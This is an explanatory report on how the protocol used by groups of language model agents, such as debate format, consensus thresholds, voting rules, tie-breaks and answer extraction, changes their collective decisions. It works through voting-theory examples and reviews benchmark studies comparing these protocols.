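# How much group decisions by language models depend on the protocol

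## How a group of language models reaches a decision

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, adds one of them, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same model can run many times in parallel, so people can put one question to several copies of it, or to several different models, and combine the answers into a single decision. The protocol is the fixed procedure for combining them. It specifies whether the models see each other's answers, how often they revise, how their votes count and what happens in a tie. Two protocols can produce different decisions from the same models on the same question, and this report is about how often that happens.

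Each participant is an agent, meaning one instance of a model that has its own prompt (the text it receives) and message history and gives an answer or a vote. Two agents can run on the same model and even start from identical prompts. Many authors define "agent" more narrowly. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, includes planning, memory and the use of tools in its definition, but a vote on a multiple-choice question needs none of those.

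### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Suppose a model is about to name one option, and its probabilities are 60% for B, 30% for C and 10% for A. A program could always choose the most likely option, B, but more often it draws at random according to the probabilities (sampling), so B comes out in about six of ten runs. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature 1 they stay the same. At 0.5 the program squares each one and rescales, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%, and near 0 the probability of B is close to 100%. Models usually write out some reasoning before they name an option, so a single early draw can change the whole argument.

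In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) relied on this to get different answers from five copies of one model. They set the temperature to 1.0 and sampled only from the most likely tokens (words or parts of words) that together make up 90% of the probability. This cut-off would rule out A in the example above.

Combining answers can help because correct answers agree with each other, while mistakes tend to differ. If three agents answer independently and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.648. With five agents, this rises to 0.683. For any individual probability p above one half, Choi and colleagues give a lower bound of 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²) on the probability that the majority of N agents is right, or 86% for a hundred agents at p = 0.6. Even p = 0.3 can be enough for the correct answer to get the most votes if the wrong answers are spread over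 many alternatives, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

Here p must be the chance of a correct answer to the particular question, not the model's average accuracy on a test. A model that always gets the same 60% of questions right, and always repeats the same wrong answer to each of the others, scores 60%, and voting among its copies does not raise that score. When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, adding copies makes the group more likely to be wrong. On a contested question with no answer key, the vote only identifies the model's most common answer.

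In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 answers per question from Google's PaLM-540B and kept the most frequent one. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. In 2023, Du and colleagues had copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. "Multi-agent debate" then became a research field. The survey by Motger and colleagues includes 14 papers from 2023 and 70 from 2025, although its search ended in July. Early researchers disagreed about how a debate should end. Du and colleagues wanted a common final answer, Chan and colleagues did not require one, and Liang and colleagues put a judge in charge.

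### One question, three agents

In an invented example, three copies of one model get this question: "A shop cuts the price of a coat by 20%, then takes another 10% off the reduced price. By how much has the price fallen in total: (A) 30%, (B) 28%, (C) 72% or (D) 25%?" The right answer is B.

The agents begin by drafting answers independently. Agent 1 multiplies 0.8 by 0.9 and answers B. Agent 2 adds the two percentages and answers A. Agent 3 multiplies correctly but reports the share of the price that remains, and answers C. By this point the designer has already chosen the number of agents, the temperature, and whether to have independent drafts at all. In this simultaneous format, all agents answer at once and see the others' answers only in the next round. In a sequential format, agent 2 would have seen agent 1's multiplication before writing anything. Motger and colleagues find that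 47.0% of 151 debate systems are simultaneous, 42.4% are sequential and 8.0% are a mixture.

The agents then exchange responses, and the designer decides who sees what. In 72.2% of the surveyed systems, every agent sees every other agent's messages, and 86.1% pass messages on word for word instead of summarising them. The prompt that Choi and colleagues used is typical. It shows an agent its peers' full responses, without names, then the agent's own last response, and asks it to use these opinions as advice in revising its answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) also describes a relay, in which each agent sees only the previous agent's answer. In the coat example, agent 3 would see agent 2's faulty addition but not agent 1's correct multiplication.

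The agents now revise their answers. A designer may ask all of them for a new answer or let some keep their old one. Choi and colleagues, for example, tried a rule under which an agent that already agrees with the majority does not revise. If agent 3 corrects its mistake and switches to B while the others keep their answers, the answers become B, A, B.

A consensus protocol ends the discussion once a set share of agents agrees. Kaesberg implements three thresholds: half, 66% and everyone. Under either of the lower two, the discussion ends now with B. Unanimity requires another round, in which agent 2's confident addition may well persuade the other two to choose A. The drafts and the first revision are the same in both cases, so the threshold alone would change the decision. The alternative is to vote after a fixed number of rounds, which is three by default in Kaesberg. Tillmann (2025) observes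 in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* that almost every system also has a cap, since agents that never agree would otherwise go on forever.

If the group votes, the designer has to define what counts as a vote. Choi and colleagues treat each agent's last answer as its vote. In Kaesberg's voting protocols, every agent writes a final solution and then all the agents vote on the solutions, so an agent can vote against its own. Some designers instead appoint a chair, an agent that writes or chooses the final decision, which most papers call a judge. Motger and colleagues find that a judge decides in 39.1% of systems and the group decides collectively in 52.3%. Unlike a majority vote, a chair can side with a single agent against the rest. Kaesberg's judge, which writes a new answer after looking at the others, could in principle return D, which no agent proposed.

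"Majority vote" in this literature usually means that the most frequent answer wins, whether or not it has more than half the votes (strictly, a plurality). But in the debate procedure in *ARLArena* (2026), an answer needs more than half the votes to end the process. With three agents and four options, the two rules can differ only when each agent picks a different answer, while with seven agents they differ on a 3–2–2 split, where the leading answer has less than half the votes.

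Protocols handle ties in different ways. If the designer had counted the first drafts on the coat question, A, B and C would have had one vote each. Kaesberg sends tied agents back for another round and takes the first agent's answer if they are still tied at the round limit. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, allows one extra round and then a tie-breaking vote. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a supervising model such as GPT-5 breaks the tie, which brings a different and perhaps stronger model into the group. The *ARLArena* procedure uses an odd number of agents to prevent ties and draws at random among the final candidates if there is no majority by the round limit. Tillmann also reports the advice to use an odd number. This prevents ties on yes-or-no questions, but three agents can still tie when there are three options, as in the coat question.

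The last choice is how a program extracts an answer from the text. When the agents' answers serve as votes, the program has to extract them before counting, so the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) includes extraction as a separate function in its voting formula. Wang and colleagues' program looked for the words "The answer is" and took what followed. In Kaesberg's consensus protocols, the last agent is told to solve the task from the latest messages, so the extracted answer is one more model answer and could differ from what the group agreed on.

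The way answers are extracted can decide a comparison between protocols. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 300 GSM8K problems. With an extraction rule from earlier work, two rounds of debate scored 75.3% and a plain vote on the agents' first answers scored 67.0%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in curly brackets in a set form, and extracted that, debate scored 88.7% and the plain vote 94.0%, so debate went from eight points ahead to five points behind. They suspect that similar parsing failures account for part of the advantage earlier papers reported for debate. This is one model on one test, but it is reason enough to check how answers were extracted before believing a difference between two protocols.

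### Notation

The steps fit into a few symbols, which follow Choi and colleagues. There are N agents and T rounds of debate. The first answer of agent i to a question x is y(i,0). A debate step D turns the answers of one round into the answers of the next:

y(i,t) = D(x; the answers from round t − 1 that agent i can see)

After T rounds of debate, a voting function V turns the N models' answers into a decision, V(y(1,T), ..., y(N,T)). When T = 0, the decision is the initial vote, V(y(1,0), ..., y(N,0)), taken without debate. In the coat example, N = 3 and the first answers are B, A and C, so the initial vote is a tie. Voting after one round gives B, and voting after the unlucky second round gives A.

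*Free-MAD* (2025) divides a protocol at the same point, into a debate stage and a decision stage. The division is useful because, when a debate starts from independent drafts, a researcher can count those drafts as an initial vote, count the answers again after the debate, and attribute the difference to D.

The formula does not cover sequential formats, where an agent also sees answers from the current round, so D needs more than the answers from round t − 1. Papers also count rounds differently. Choi and colleagues and *Free-MAD* start counting at the first exchange, whereas *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) counts the independent first verdicts as round 1. Its simultaneous debates stop at consensus or after four rounds, and those four rounds correspond to T = 3.

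### Protocol, composition and prompt wording

Motger and colleagues use "protocol" only for the order and timing of messages. The wider sense used above covers everything from the first exchange to the tie-break, but not the group's composition (which models are in it) or the wording of the prompts.

Some experiments are hard to classify as changes to the wording, the mix of models or the protocol. Choi and colleagues tested agents they called heterogeneous, which were copies of one Qwen model prompted to play roles such as doctor, psychologist and mathematician. This is a uniform group with varied wording, because a mixed group would need different models. Kaesberg used one prompt that tells agents to respond very critically, which is a change in wording, and another that forbids them to share their final solutions. The second is also only a sentence in a prompt, but it belongs to the protocol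 because it changes what information passes between the agents.

Results are hard to interpret when an experiment changes the models and the protocol together. If a group of different models using a new voting rule beats a group of identical models using the old one, the gain may come from a stronger model in the mixed group rather than from the rule. Motger and colleagues raise this problem for mixed groups. They count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in a debate system, many of which researchers leave unstated. A test can isolate the protocol's effect by keeping the models and the prompt wording the same.

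### Three measures of sensitivity

Most papers measure a protocol's effect as a change in accuracy, the share of questions the group gets right. This requires an answer key, and accuracy can stay the same even when many individual decisions change. The flip rate, which needs no answer key, is the share of cases whose decision changes when the protocol changes. Researchers can also compare the distribution of verdicts, which is how often each possible verdict occurs across all cases.

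Suppose two protocols decide the same ten insurance claims, and suppose for the sake of the example that each claim has a correct verdict.

| Case | Correct verdict | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay | pay | pay | yes |
| 2 | pay | pay | pay | yes |
| 3 | refuse | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 4 | refuse | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 5 | refuse | pay | refuse | no |
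| 6 | refuse | pay | refuse | no |
| 7 | refuse | pay | refuse | no |
| 8 | pay | pay | refuse | no |
| 9 | pay | pay | refuse | no |
| 10 | pay | pay | refuse | no |

Both protocols decide seven of the ten claims correctly, so accuracy does not change. But they disagree on six claims (cases 5 to 10), a flip rate of 60%, and the share of claims paid falls from 80% to 20%. An insurer who looked only at accuracy would call the protocols equivalent, even though the choice between them determines whether six claimants are paid.

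Accuracy limits the flip rate. If the two protocols have accuracies a and b, the flip rate is at least the difference between a and b and at most 2 − a − b (or 100%, if that is smaller). When both are 70% accurate, the maximum is 60%, which the table reaches; when both are 95% accurate, it is 10%. So changing the protocol can change few decisions when strong models answer easy questions with a known answer, but contested questions have no such maximum.

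The distribution of verdicts can hide flips too. In the table, every flip goes from pay to refuse, so the 60% flip rate lowers the share of claims paid by 60 percentage points. If three flips had gone each way, the share would not have changed. The raw flip rate, in turn, overstates the protocol's effect, because agents sample their answers and some decisions change even when the same protocol is run again. The rate of these changes is called the noise floor.

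## Voting rules and how they pick different winners

A voting rule determines how the agents' ballots produce a winner. Instead of collecting one answer from each agent, a designer can ask agents to rank all the options, mark every option they find acceptable, or score each one. There are several ways to count each kind of ballot, and two rules can pick different winners from the same ballots.

### Nine agents, three winners

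Suppose nine agents rank three options like this:

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Plurality counts first places and ignores the rest of the ballot. A has four, C three and B two, so A wins.

Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, passes each of its ballots to the next option on that ballot, and repeats this until one option has more than half the votes. Here it eliminates B first, and both of B's ballots go to C, which then beats A by 5 to 4.

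The Borda count gives each option points for its position in each ranking. With m options, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place 0, so here the points are 2, 1 and 0. B wins with 2 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 11 points, while A earns 4 × 2 = 8 and C earns 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

Ranked pairs starts from head-to-head contests. B beats C by 6 to 3 and A by 5 to 4, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The rule accepts these results one at a time, largest majority first, and skips any that contradicts those already accepted. None does here, so the final order is B, C, A. Two less common rules also elect B. Minimax picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and B has no defeats. Bucklin voting elects an option with more than half the first places and, if there is none, adds in the second places, which gives B nine votes, C five and A four.

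Some rules need more information than a ranking provides. In approval voting, each agent approves any number of options, and the option with the most approvals wins. In cumulative voting, each agent distributes a fixed number of points, say ten, among the options. In range voting, each agent scores every option on a fixed scale. The option with the highest total wins under both of these rules. The nine rankings alone do not determine the winner under any of the three. Under approval voting, A wins if every agent approves only its first choice, and B wins if every agent approves its first two. If only the two agents in the bottom row approve a second option, C wins with five approvals to A's four and B's two. The result therefore depends heavily on how many options each agent approves, and if agreeable agents approve nearly everything, the totals will barely differ. All these rules give every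 agent equal weight, unlike confidence weighting.

B beats each rival head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. A loses to each rival and is the Condorcet loser, yet plurality elects it. According to *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026), the Borda count is the only rule based on points for position that never elects a Condorcet loser, so even a small change to its points can lose this guarantee. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) tested a rule that awards 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. On the nine ballots above, A would score 5.67, B 5.5 and C 5.33, so A would win again.

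### What each rule gets wrong

Voting theorists compare rules by criteria that seem reasonable. The majority criterion requires an option to win if more than half the agents rank it first. The Condorcet criterion requires an option to win if it beats every other option in head-to-head votes. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the group's order of two options depends only on how agents order those two, so withdrawing a loser cannot change the winner. Monotonicity means that a winning option cannot lose because an agent ranked it higher. Consistency means that if two separate groups elect the same option, the combined group elects it too.

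Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, check several rules against these five criteria:

| Rule | Majority | Condorcet | Independence | Monotonicity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | keeps | breaks | breaks | keeps | keeps |
| Instant runoff | keeps | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| Borda count | breaks | breaks | breaks | keeps | keeps |
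| Ranked pairs | keeps | keeps | breaks | keeps | breaks |
| Range voting | breaks | breaks | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| One agent's ballot decides | breaks | breaks | keeps | keeps | keeps |

Approval voting is range voting with only the scores 0 and 1, so its row in the table is the same as range voting's. Both satisfy independence only if agents keep their scores for the remaining options when one is withdrawn, and language models might not do this. Cumulative voting fails the majority and Condorcet criteria. It also fails independence, because when an option is withdrawn, agents have to move the points they gave it to other options.

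The nine ballots show two of the independence failures. If C withdraws, its three ballots go to B, and plurality elects B instead of A. If A withdraws, instant runoff elects B instead of C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a five-person example for the Borda count. Three people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6, although a majority puts blue first. Without green, blue would win by 3 to 2.

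Instant runoff can violate monotonicity, meaning that an option can lose because some agents ranked it higher, but an example requires a larger group. Suppose 17 agents vote: six rank X first, five rank Z over X over Y, four rank Y over Z over X, and two rank Y over X over Z. Z is eliminated first, and X beats Y by 11 to 6. If the last two agents move X up to first place, X has eight first places, Z has five and Y has four. Y is then eliminated, its four ballots pass to Z, and X loses by 9 to 8.

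In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranked ballots can avoid every failure of this kind. Suppose a rule turns any possible set of rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If the rule satisfies independence and puts X above Y whenever every agent does, it always copies the ranking of one fixed agent. Cycles show the source of the difficulty. If three agents rank A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. Whichever option wins, another one beats it head to head and would win a majority vote if the third withdrew.

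Zhao and colleagues take Arrow's theorem to mean that every voting system has fundamental flaws, and they conclude that developers should try a wider range of rules. The premise is fair for ranked ballots, but the conclusion does not follow, because the theorem does not imply that all rules are equally bad, that their failures are common, or that using several rules makes a group safer. If one option beats every other head to head (the Condorcet winner), ranked pairs elects it and still elects it after any loser withdraws. Range and approval voting fall outside the theorem because their ballots are not rankings. The theorem also does not cover accuracy. On a question with an answer key, a designer mainly wants to know how often the rule picks the right answer, and the Condorcet winner can be wrong.

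### When the rule cannot matter

With only two options, plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count and ranked pairs all elect whichever option more agents prefer. Rules that use scores can still pick the other option. If five agents give A 6 points and B 5, while four give A 0 and B 10, then B wins the range vote by 65 to 30 despite losing the plurality vote.

With three or more options, plurality, instant runoff, ranked pairs, minimax and Bucklin all pick any option that more than half the voters rank first. The Borda count requires a larger share to guarantee a win. In the worst case for the leading option, all its supporters rank the same rival second, and everyone else ranks that rival first and the leader last. With m options, each supporter then puts the leader one point ahead of the rival, and each opponent puts it m − 1 points behind. The leader is certain to win only if more than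 (m − 1)/m of voters rank it first, which is two thirds with three options, three quarters with four and nine tenths with ten.

Copies of one model often give the same first answer, so on many questions one option will have a majority and most rules will pick the same winner. The choice of rule matters more when there are many options, when the question is hard enough to split the agents, or when the group mixes models that favour different answers. Even then, it matters only if the lower rankings on the ballots favour a different option. *Compare to Correct* (2026) gives two sets of seven ballots in which A has three first places and B and C have two each, but the head-to-head winner differs between the sets. Plurality elects A both times. Programs usually record only one answer from each agent, which is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

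### The first large comparison

Zhao and colleagues first surveyed 52 systems in which several language models work together. In 23, one agent or a small leading group made the decisions. Another 13 used plurality, in a broad sense that includes unanimous consensus, and one used externally set payoffs. The remaining 15 had no collective decision or did not specify one. None of the systems that voted took account of agents' choices below their first.

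They then tested ten methods on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects with four options per question; MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options; and ARC-Challenge, which has grade-school science questions. Each group had ten copies of one model, and each copy ranked all the options independently. The researchers counted the same rankings under six rules: plurality, Bucklin, Borda, instant runoff, minimax and ranked pairs. They also collected scores for range voting. The other three methods let one agent decide: a randomly chosen voter, an extra agent that read all ten ballots, or an extra agent that read random ballots instead of the real ones.

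Each cell below starts with the accuracy, in per cent, of one randomly chosen agent. The range after the arrow goes from the worst to the best of the six ranked rules. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.6 → 81.9–82.5 | 46.9 → 47.3–47.8 | 92.5 → 92.7–92.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8 → 65.5–65.9 | 25.9 → 26.5–28.5 | 76.9 → 77.9–78.2 |
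| Qwen, 110B | 72.8 → 72.7–72.9 | 44.8 → 44.6–45.1 | 87.7 → 88.0–88.1 |
| Qwen, 72B | 69.7 → 69.9–70.0 | 36.8 → 36.7–37.3 | 85.8 → 85.8–86.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.3 → 73.7–73.9 | 43.2 → 42.8–43.6 | 87.8 → 88.1–88.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 61.7 → 64.1–64.9 | 31.9 → 34.8–36.7 | 79.3 → 82.0–83.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.0 → 45.7–46.4 | 21.3 → 22.2–24.5 | 66.2 → 70.0–71.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.4 → 56.8–57.1 | 29.9 → 30.7–31.7 | 71.0 → 71.6–71.7 |

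Voting raised GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU by more than six points, but it did almost nothing for the two Qwen models. The choice among the six rules mattered much less. The best and worst rules were within one point in 20 of the 24 cells, and the largest gap was 2.3 points.

Even some of the larger gaps come from very few questions. Zhao and colleagues could use a question only if all ten agents returned a complete ranking in the right format, which small models often failed to do. Llama-3-8B managed this on 261 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, so its 2.3-point gap amounts to about six questions. The GPT-3.5 result on MMLU-Pro is better evidence because it covers 1,283 usable questions, and there Borda beat plurality and instant runoff by two points. But Borda was the worst of the six rules for GLM-4-9B on the same benchmark, so the GPT-3.5 result does not show that Borda is the better rule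 for ten-option questions.

The voting rule may also affect accuracy more in some subjects than it does overall. With GPT-4, ranked pairs was 3.7 points less accurate than plurality on professional accounting, while the overall difference on MMLU was 0.6 points. Each subject had 100 questions, so the accounting difference could easily be noise.

Results under range voting varied far more. GPT-4 scored 80.7% on MMLU, five points above a single ranked ballot. Much of this gain appeared with only one agent, so that part came from asking for scores, not from combining them. Several small models appeared to do much worse under range voting. Mistral-7B scored 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, against 71.0% for a single ranked ballot, but the two percentages cover different sets of questions, because all ten agents gave valid score ballots on only 373 questions, compared with 1,033 for rankings.

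An extra agent that read the ballots and chose an answer was rarely more accurate than a simple count. With GPT-4, it scored 82.1% on MMLU, about the same as the voting rules. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 52.8% on ARC-Challenge, more than 17 points below any of the six voting rules. When the agent read random ballots instead, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge with the 72B Qwen model fell from 85.8% to 36.7%, so it must have been following the ballots even when they were worthless.

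Most rules started to beat a single agent once the group had three members, though Borda needed a few more to level off. The GPT models did noticeably worse with two agents than with one. Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the ten GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents with random voters. Most rules held up until about four of the ten were random, and plurality did at least as well as more elaborate rules. This is plausible because random votes scatter across the options and rarely overturn a clear lead. The method that relied on an extra agent to read the ballots was the first to collapse when that agent became unreliable.

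Ranked rules have an advantage when the group needs a shortlist, because Borda and ranked pairs were better than plurality at pushing wrong answers to the bottom of the group's ranking. For a single answer to a question with an answer key, the experiment gives little reason to abandon plurality. However, it covers only uniform groups of models from 2023 and 2024, and mixed groups should produce fewer first-place majorities.

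### Later comparisons

At first sight, Wang, Wang and Huang found a bigger effect. They took eight responses per question from each of ten models on six tests, and compared ordinary voting on single answers with three ways of counting ranked answers. With ranked answers, average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.2–76.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 68.0% to 70.7–71.6% for Llama-3-8B, but by at most half a percentage point for GPT-4 Turbo.

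However, the single answers and the ranked answers came from different prompts, so the gains could come from the prompt as well as the voting rule. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by asking for one ranked response and keeping only its top answer. This brought no consistent improvement, and they concluded that the voting rule was responsible for the gains. But on WikiData, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions, their method beat ordinary voting even when each response listed only one candidate. With one candidate per ballot, there are no lower places to count, so that part of the gain must come from the prompt or from chance.

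The three ranked rules can be compared without this problem because they all used the ranking prompt. Averaged over the six tests, instant runoff, Borda and the 1, 1/2, 1/3 rule differ by at most 1.1 points for any of the ten models. The 1, 1/2, 1/3 rule has the highest average for six models and instant runoff for the other four. Borda never has the highest average, even though it is the only positional scoring rule that cannot elect a Condorcet loser.

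With Llama-3-8B on a test of everyday knowledge, rankings also reduced ties, from 5.1% of questions under ordinary voting to between 2.3% and 4.4% under the ranked rules. A ranked rule therefore still needs a tie-break. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark of tactical voting, breaks ties by a fixed order of priority among the options. In instant runoff, this order also decides which option to eliminate when two are tied for last.

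Kostina et al. (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, had language models rank the values expressed in interviews, then combined the rankings from every possible group of three out of four models. Majority voting and Borda improved on the average single model by nearly the same amount, even though mixing different models leaves more room for the rules to produce different results. All the rules they tried gained 8 to 10 points on two of the three measures.

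Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, had five agents diagnose patients by choosing among 49 diseases. To catch mistakes that most agents share, they added a separate estimate of how likely the patient's symptoms would be under each disease. They report that combining this estimate with the agents' own probabilities beat all the voting methods they tested, with the largest gain on cases where the agents disagreed. They were evaluating their own method on synthetic cases, but the result fits the pattern in the other experiments, where a different way of counting the same answers changes accuracy very little.

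Contested questions may be different. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) tests how well voting rules find a statement that people with different views can accept, using synthetic preferences over written statements. Among the standard rules, Borda did best by the study's measure of common ground, ahead of the Schulze method (another head-to-head rule) and instant runoff. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random. A statement that a minority loves and everyone else dislikes can win a plurality vote, as A does in the nine-agent example. Borda was again the best standard rule, and plurality the worst, on real preference data from outside AI. These results depend on the measure of common ground, but they are the clearest case for a ranked rule when no answer is correct.

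### Changing the ballot or the order of the options

A recount keeps the ballots fixed, but in practice a designer who switches from plurality to approval voting also has to ask the agents a different question, which may shift their preferences. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) measured this with 24 proposed city projects in Zurich. They had 180 agents vote in each of four formats: approve any number of projects, approve exactly five, distribute ten points, or rank a top five. They compared the results with votes from 180 students in the same formats.

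The researchers ranked the 24 projects by total support under each format, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of project pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed rankings score −1. The average across formats was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.45 for LLaMA-2 70B. If there are no ties, switching formats therefore reverses about 10%, 15% and 28% of the pairs, respectively. As a rough measure of noise, the ranking at temperature 1 agreed with those at 0.5 and 1.5 with a tau above 0.8, so switching formats changed GPT-4 Turbo's ranking only modestly more than changing the temperature did.

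Formatting failures are part of the problem for LLaMA-2, which often gave out more than its ten points. Its ranked ballots agreed least with its other formats, whereas GPT-4 was most consistent when distributing points. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that cumulative voting may suit language models better than ranking, but two models from 2023 are weak evidence for this. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents voted on 27 public transport policies. The top policies were stable whether agents approved exactly five, approved any number or ranked up to five.

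The order in which projects are listed can affect the result more than the ballot format does. When Yang and colleagues reversed the list, LLaMA-2's group ranking had a tau of −0.2 with its original ranking, a weak negative correlation. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but reversing only the projects' identification numbers, and not their order, moved some of its lowest-ranked projects towards the top. The agents did not simply favour projects near the top of the list, so there is no simple correction. If every agent sees the same list, no voting rule can remove the effect, because the ballots are already distorted.

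### Choosing several winners

When a group picks several winners, the rule can matter much more. In *Generative AI voting* (2024, published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras simulated voters in US presidential elections and in a participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Six language models, including GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama3-8B, received descriptions of real voters and filled in ballots for them.

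The researchers counted the Aarau ballots in three ways. The usual rule, utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular project, then the next, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Phragmén's rule is also designed for proportional representation but uses a different procedure.

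The models reproduced individual voters' ballots poorly. In the actual Aarau vote, a person's ballot and the model's version agreed 5.7% on average, compared with 84.5% in the two-way US elections. The collective results were much closer. The winners from simulated and human ballots matched at 69.9% on average under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, which Majumdar and colleagues give as 31.6% higher than under utilitarian greedy. These proportional rules also produced more consistent winners when the ballot format changed. The human voters' choices were 97.1% consistent across formats and the models' between 71% and 76%, but the winners under equal shares still agreed more than 80%.

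Part of this advantage comes from list length. Equal shares tends to fund many cheap projects instead of a few expensive ones, and longer lists of winners are likely to overlap more. When Majumdar and colleagues cut the list to the same length as the greedy rule's, the advantage in matching the human result shrank from 31.6% to 22.8%. They attribute the rest to the cheap projects, which need so little support that they stay funded even when many ballots change. A group that must choose one answer has no such projects, so this robustness to model errors is no reason to expect a proportional rule to help it.

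## Voting compared with consensus

Unlike the rules in the previous section, a consensus protocol does not need ballots. Switching from voting to consensus changes how the models discuss the question as well as how their answers are counted, so it could matter more than switching from plurality to Borda. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) report that voting scored 13.2 points higher than consensus on tests of reasoning, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on tests of knowledge. They recommend choosing the protocol by the type of task. With the larger of their two models, however, most of the difference disappears, and part of what remains may come from how the answers were extracted.

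### How the experiment worked

Each group had three copies of Llama 3, an open model Meta released in 2024, with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B below). For every question, the model first generated three relevant expert roles, and each copy played one. For a question about which local choir had sung at a concert hall in Southampton, the roles were a music connoisseur, a choir conductor and a music journalist.

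The agents spoke in turn. The first proposed an answer. Each of the others said whether it agreed with the previous message, and could improve the answer or propose a new one. Each agent saw only the messages from the last two rounds, including those of all other agents, and the discussion lasted at most five rounds.

The three consensus protocols required agreement from more than half of the agents (majority), more than 66% (supermajority) or all of them (unanimity). In the four voting protocols, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted on their final solutions. Simple voting gave each agent one vote. Ranked voting added up the ranks that agents gave each solution, which amounts to a Borda count. The other two used cumulative and approval ballots.

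The knowledge tests were MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which Zhao and colleagues also used, and GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The reasoning tests were StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"; MuSR, which has long murder mysteries; and SQuAD 2.0, which asks for information from a passage that may not contain it. The researchers tested each protocol on between 152 and 375 questions per test and ran everything three times.

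In the table, "one agent" is a single copy of the model that reasons in writing before it answers. The other columns show the average for each kind of protocol, excluding approval voting, which the researchers also left out of their averages. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on SQuAD, where the score (F1) measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

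| Test | 8B, one agent | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, one agent | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
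| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

### What remains with the larger model

Both headline figures come from the 8B model. Voting's 13.2-point lead over consensus on reasoning is the average of 13.1 points on SQuAD, 0.2 on StrategyQA and 26.4 on MuSR, so MuSR accounts for two thirds of it. But Kaesberg and colleagues say in an appendix that the 8B model failed to follow the prompt on MuSR, both alone and in the consensus groups. The 70B model did follow it, and with that model consensus beat voting by 1.3 points on MuSR. So the largest gap in the study is mostly due to a formatting failure. The same failure inflates voting's reported 10.4-point lead over a single agent on reasoning, which falls to 3.0 points without MuSR.

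With the 70B model, voting leads by an average of 4.4 points on the reasoning tests, and consensus leads by 0.7 on the knowledge tests. SQuAD accounts for all of the 4.4 points, because the differences on the other two reasoning tests, 1.0 and 1.3 points, go in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Voting also leads on MMLU, a knowledge test, which goes against the recommendation to use consensus for knowledge tasks.

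With the 70B model, a single agent beats both averages on four of the six tests. The groups do better only on SQuAD and StrategyQA, by about two points under voting. All the baselines are single agents, so the groups are not compared with a vote on independent answers taken before any discussion. The gains on these two tests could therefore come from having several answers to choose from rather than from the discussion.

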